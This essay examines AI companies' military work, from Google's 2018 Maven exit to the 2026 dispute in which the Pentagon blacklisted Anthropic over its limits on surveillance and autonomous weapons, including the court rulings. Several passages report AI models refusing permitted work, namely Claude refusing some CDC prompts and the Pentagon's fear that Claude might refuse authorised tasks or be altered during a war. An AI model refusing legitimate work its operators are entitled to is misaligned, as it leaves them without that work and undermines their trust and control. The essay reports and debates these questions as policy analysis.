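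Much of this use is unrelated to targeting. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. But Kraus writes that in the first half of 2026 Maven's software also reportedly supported the American war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president.

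This history offers little evidence that Google's exit did lasting damage. The most serious charge comes from a Maven team member, who blamed Google's resistance for the ten deaths in the 2021 Kabul drone strike. The charge fits the dates poorly, since the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms until early 2020. Smaller vendors had also done most of the work on ordinary drone video. The protest may still have slowed the work by frightening other companies or taking up the team's time, but nobody seems to have measured this.

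The military was reluctant too, and there were other obstacles that had little to do with engineers' moral objections. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms, and many other potential users held back in 2018. A strong sceptic of Maven took over the agency that had absorbed much of its work in 2022, and needed a few years to come round. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) urges the Pentagon to buy from small, specialised firms and drop failures quickly. It also recommends keeping but modernising testing and oversight, since carelessness there could discourage soldiers from adopting AI.

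All this assumes that using Maven more improves defence. The Brennan Center notes that military leaders credit the programme with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets, but many claims about how well military AI works remain untested. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A count of targets per day can't show whether he was checking each one properly. If he was, the software had saved him a great deal of work, but if he wasn't, the human review that Google once offered its staff as reassurance had become a formality.

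Google's exit may have left the Pentagon with less choice of suppliers. The Pentagon now relies on one company for software used in targeting, supply and budgeting, and a rival as large as Google might have given it an alternative. But this is speculative, since Google was working on algorithms and might never have built a competing platform.

### Can China simply give orders?

On paper, Beijing can demand the help from tech companies that Washington has to request. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he set up a commission to oversee it, with himself as chair. A national intelligence law passed that year requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Chinese companies have no independent court in which to challenge such a demand, and engineers who petitioned publicly against an army contract would be taking a serious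 risk.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two analysts of Chinese technology policy, argued in 2021 that American officials had mistaken this ambition for something China had already achieved. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, their paper for the Center for a New American Security, argues that Beijing pushes the policy so hard because China's civilian and military industries have been so separate. State-owned arms companies dominate the defence market, and private firms have struggled to enter it. The government has relied heavily on incentives to attract them, and Chinese planners have studied America's links between the Pentagon, universities and business as a model.

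For *Harnessed Lightning*, also published in 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET examined the Chinese army's purchasing records and found that most of its AI suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. This suggests that fusion is more than a slogan. But a young company that wants the army's business is working for it voluntarily, as Palantir does for the Pentagon.

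Neither study shows what happens when a large Chinese company would rather refuse military work, because such refusals seldom become public. The party could probably force the company to sign a contract. It is less clear whether it could also make unwilling engineers do good work. Buchanan and Imbrie are right that Beijing has powers Washington lacks, but the evidence suggests that much of China's military AI comes from suppliers who were willing anyway.

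### Do engineers owe the state their help?

Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, used the contrast with China to criticise Google more harshly. In *Good for Google, Bad for America*, published in The New York Times in August 2019, he attacked the company for opening an AI laboratory in Beijing while ending its work for the Pentagon. He regarded AI as primarily a military technology, and claimed that military-civil fusion, which the Communist Party had written into its constitution, required all research done in China to be shared with the army. That overstates the text, which only lists fusion among several national strategies. A weaker version of his point holds, because Google could not know who in China would use its researchers' work, but that is also true of anything Google publishes in California.

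In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and another of its executives, Nicholas Zamiska, argue that Silicon Valley grew up with the government's help and then devoted its talent to consumer products. They say its engineers have an obligation to take part in the country's defence. In a 2020 passage quoted by Aiken and colleagues, Karp wrote that if we ask people to put themselves in harm's way, "we have a duty to give them what they need".

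The New Fire is most persuasive when it argues from democracy. Voters elect a government, the government decides whether to fight, and soldiers go where it sends them. Those soldiers protect the engineers, whose industry public money helped to build. If a few thousand engineers can withhold a tool because they dislike a policy, they overrule the voters without sharing the soldiers' risks. On this view, engineers should oppose a bad war at the ballot box and equip the troops in the meantime.

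This should trouble anyone who thinks signing a petition settles the matter. Still, American soldiers are volunteers, and the freedom to turn down a job is one of the things they defend. Google's employees did not stop the government from buying the software elsewhere, and it promptly did so. Engineers can also repay a debt to the public through taxes, as everyone else does, without having to work on a particular contract.

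Buchanan and Imbrie also want engineers to help, but they think a democracy has to persuade them, and that limits on how it uses AI help make its cause worth joining. Karp and Zamiska start from the premise that engineers have a duty to help. They believe an engineer who distrusts the government's conduct has a reason to argue and vote, but not to refuse the work.

Palantir would profit if the country agreed with Karp and Zamiska. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) places it among a growing number of companies making similar arguments, including Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that is putting more than $1 billion into defence technology while calling for deregulation. This financial interest does not refute the argument, and a Google more willing to do defence work would also be a stronger competitor to Palantir. Palantir's success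 is a bigger problem for Karp and Zamiska, because they can hardly say that the Pentagon went without the technology when their own company supplied it. They can still say that Google's engineers behaved badly.

The evidence therefore suggests that the refusal did little harm to American defence, perhaps causing some delay and narrowing the choice of suppliers. The harm was small because other companies could do the work, and even Maven's first demo had come from a startup. Far fewer companies can build a leading general-purpose model, so one refusal now removes a larger share of the supply. Yet when Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in 2026, Nolan named six companies, including Google, that had accepted similar ones.

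## Who sets the ethical limits when AI companies work with the military?

In 2018 Google's employees wanted their company to stay out of military work altogether. Anthropic, the company at the centre of the 2026 dispute, by contrast had clearance for classified projects, sold its Claude models to the Pentagon and hoped to sell more. But it refused to allow two uses, and the Pentagon would not accept a supplier that ruled out any lawful use.

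### How the argument moved to terms

Google loosened its rules in February 2025, when it removed its 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance from its public website. That July the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Anthropic's limits predated the award. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the company's case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. The usage policy that applied to the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans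 and lethal autonomous warfare. Pentagon officials knew this when they gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In a memo on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

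### The two uses Anthropic refused

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the refusal on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. His main argument for the refusal on surveillance was that the law had not been written with AI in mind, though he also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

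Legal experts described a gap in surveillance law to Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan. The Fourth Amendment and several statutes appear to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans, but an agency can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system assemble it into a detailed picture of someone's life.

The Pentagon said it wanted neither use. According to WFMD, a local radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But if the experts are right about bought data, some of what Amodei meant by mass surveillance is legal, and a clause permitting all lawful uses would allow it. Parnell's statement also does not specify how much human involvement in weapons is enough.

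On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called his concerns "understandable", and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats seem hard to reconcile, because they imply that the company is both a danger to the military and indispensable to it. Amodei answered publicly on the 26th that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

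On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, dated 3 March, reached the company on the 4th.

### Two laws, two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

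| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| First ruling | 26 March: court suspends the designation | 8 April: court refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on almost every claim | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |

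Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. By the summer the government's lawyers had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and relied on a lack of "trust". In her order, Lin cited conduct that didn't fit with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here".

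Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, saw an ordinary contract dispute. In passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he observes that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations over the clause collapsed. The majority also held that the law does not require bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean only skilfully arranging or controlling something. They focused on what Anthropic does, whatever its motive.

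Karen Henderson dissented. She read the same law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk by being willing and able to enforce restrictions in its own contract. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

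The laws are worded differently, so the two courts could disagree about supply-chain risk without either misreading its statute. But they can't both be right about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas's chronology explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic better than it explains why the Pentagon went further. Michael's memo included the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons.

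Neither case is over. The government appealed the March injunction, according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that it would probably appeal the August ruling too. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

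Meanwhile the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). A memo of 5 March gave military offices 180 days to finish the removal. That deadline passed at the start of September, but the removal was apparently incomplete when the appeals court ruled.

### What a contract can enforce on a network the supplier cannot see

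Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but Lin's order describes much weaker control. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude or the risk score that Claude Gov gives each prompt, and the scoring cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivering it.

Suppose an analyst loads purchased data on a million Americans into Claude Gov and asks for a list of people who attended a protest. That would probably break Anthropic's terms, but nobody at the company would know. Anthropic could end the contract or sue only if someone told it, and that person might be disclosing classified information. The terms can still help inside the Pentagon by giving a lawyer or a nervous officer a written reason to refuse, but only if such people are there and their superiors listen.

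A limit trained into a model needs no monitoring, because a model that refuses a request on the open internet may also refuse it on a classified network. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The Pentagon's worry about future models has some substance. Anthropic cannot change a model already in use, but the military will want the next one, and Katsas remarked at the May hearing that AI three months on would be "totally different". His majority opinion held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work that officials considered authorised. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why that would not be enough. Still, a test could miss a refusal that occurs only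 in rare circumstances.

Michael had one piece of evidence for something closer to a veto. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. This would have made the limit more flexible, since otherwise there would have been no exceptions. But an officer could reasonably object to calling a company in San Francisco during an operation.

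### Google signs, and its staff object

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan reports that, under the agreement, Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, and "should not be used" for either. Experts told her that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses.

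OpenAI said publicly that it shared Anthropic's limits, then signed its own agreement soon after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The agreement seemed to Bullock to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the text. After a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

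Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against their company's deal when the news leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to stop the agreement, called it "shameful". In March, employees of Google and OpenAI had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its Washington case.

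The 2018 letter had about five times as many signatures and ended a contract. Laura Nolan, the engineer who quit over Maven, blames the closure of Google's internal forums, layoffs, and executives who think AI may replace engineers. A DeepMind researcher told the reporter that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it.

These explanations are plausible, but the Pentagon had also made it riskier to refuse. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and lose only one contract. In 2026 its managers had just seen Hegseth try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, so they could tell staff that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. They could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

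### Who should decide?

Hegseth said the president and the American people should decide, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no such power over Amodei. If companies set the limits, a military that buys from several of them would also have to remember what each one forbids, perhaps during a battle. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the practical version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

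This is a good argument against letting a company approve operations one at a time, which Amodei said Anthropic had never tried to do. It is a weaker argument for the clause, because voters can punish only what they find out about, and on a classified network the officials who want to do something also largely decide whether it is lawful. Winning an election also doesn't entitle a government to get every product on its own terms, unless Congress has passed a law saying so.

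Anthropic held that a supplier may state its terms and the customer may go elsewhere. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't suit it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its vendors freely. A supplier also knows how its product fails. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models and were not a judgement on how the military runs its operations.

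That reasoning applies well to autonomous weapons, since a manufacturer's warning about when its product will fail deserves a hearing. It applies badly to surveillance, because whether the government should be free to analyse bought data about Americans is a political question, and building Claude gives Amodei no special authority on it. There is also a danger that when very few companies can build the best models, one company's terms become national policy. That danger was not acute in this case, since Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

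Employees also have a claim to set limits, because they know what the models can do and may be the only people outside the government able to notice when a company gives up its limits. The DeepMind researcher pointed out that nobody had trained or evaluated these general-purpose models for surveillance or weapons. But nobody elected the engineers, and a thousand signatures is a small fraction of Google's workforce. The case for telling staff what they are building and letting them decline to work on it is much stronger than the case for letting them cancel a contract that the rest of the company accepts.

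Congress could answer most of these objections with a single statute. Unlike the guardrails in Biden's memorandum, a statute would bind every supplier and every later president. It could also close the gap on bought data, which no contract with a single company can do, and require inspectors with clearances to check how the military uses AI, so that compliance would no longer depend on leaks.

Congress is slow, and its laws don't settle every question. In 2018 it passed the law at issue in the Washington case, and three judges disagreed about whether that law covers an American company that negotiates openly. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

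Congress is still the right body to write the rules, above all on surveillance. Until it does, letting suppliers decline particular uses seems the least bad arrangement, provided they state their limits openly before they sign and the Pentagon can still buy elsewhere. The government loses little by this if it has other suppliers. But if it can also punish a company for declining, the government of the day will set the limits.

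### What this does to the book's argument

Buchanan and Imbrie's argument depends on companies being willing to cooperate with the military if there are limits. Anthropic, which Buchanan has advised, was one such company. It worked for the Pentagon under limits and gave up most of them when asked.

The Pentagon gave up Anthropic's cooperation to be rid of the limits attached to it, which is contrary to what the argument requires. It could do this because six other companies had accepted its terms or soon would. The government has reason to agree to limits only with suppliers it cannot replace, and Hegseth evidently thought he could replace Anthropic.

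The contrast with China also looks weaker. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which is close to what Buchanan and Imbrie say the Chinese Communist Party does to its companies. He did not carry out that threat. He did carry out another, but Anthropic could challenge it in court, with open support from its rivals' employees, and won in August. But the appeals court's ruling in September leaves the Pentagon free to exclude a company for insisting on limits, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that other American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.
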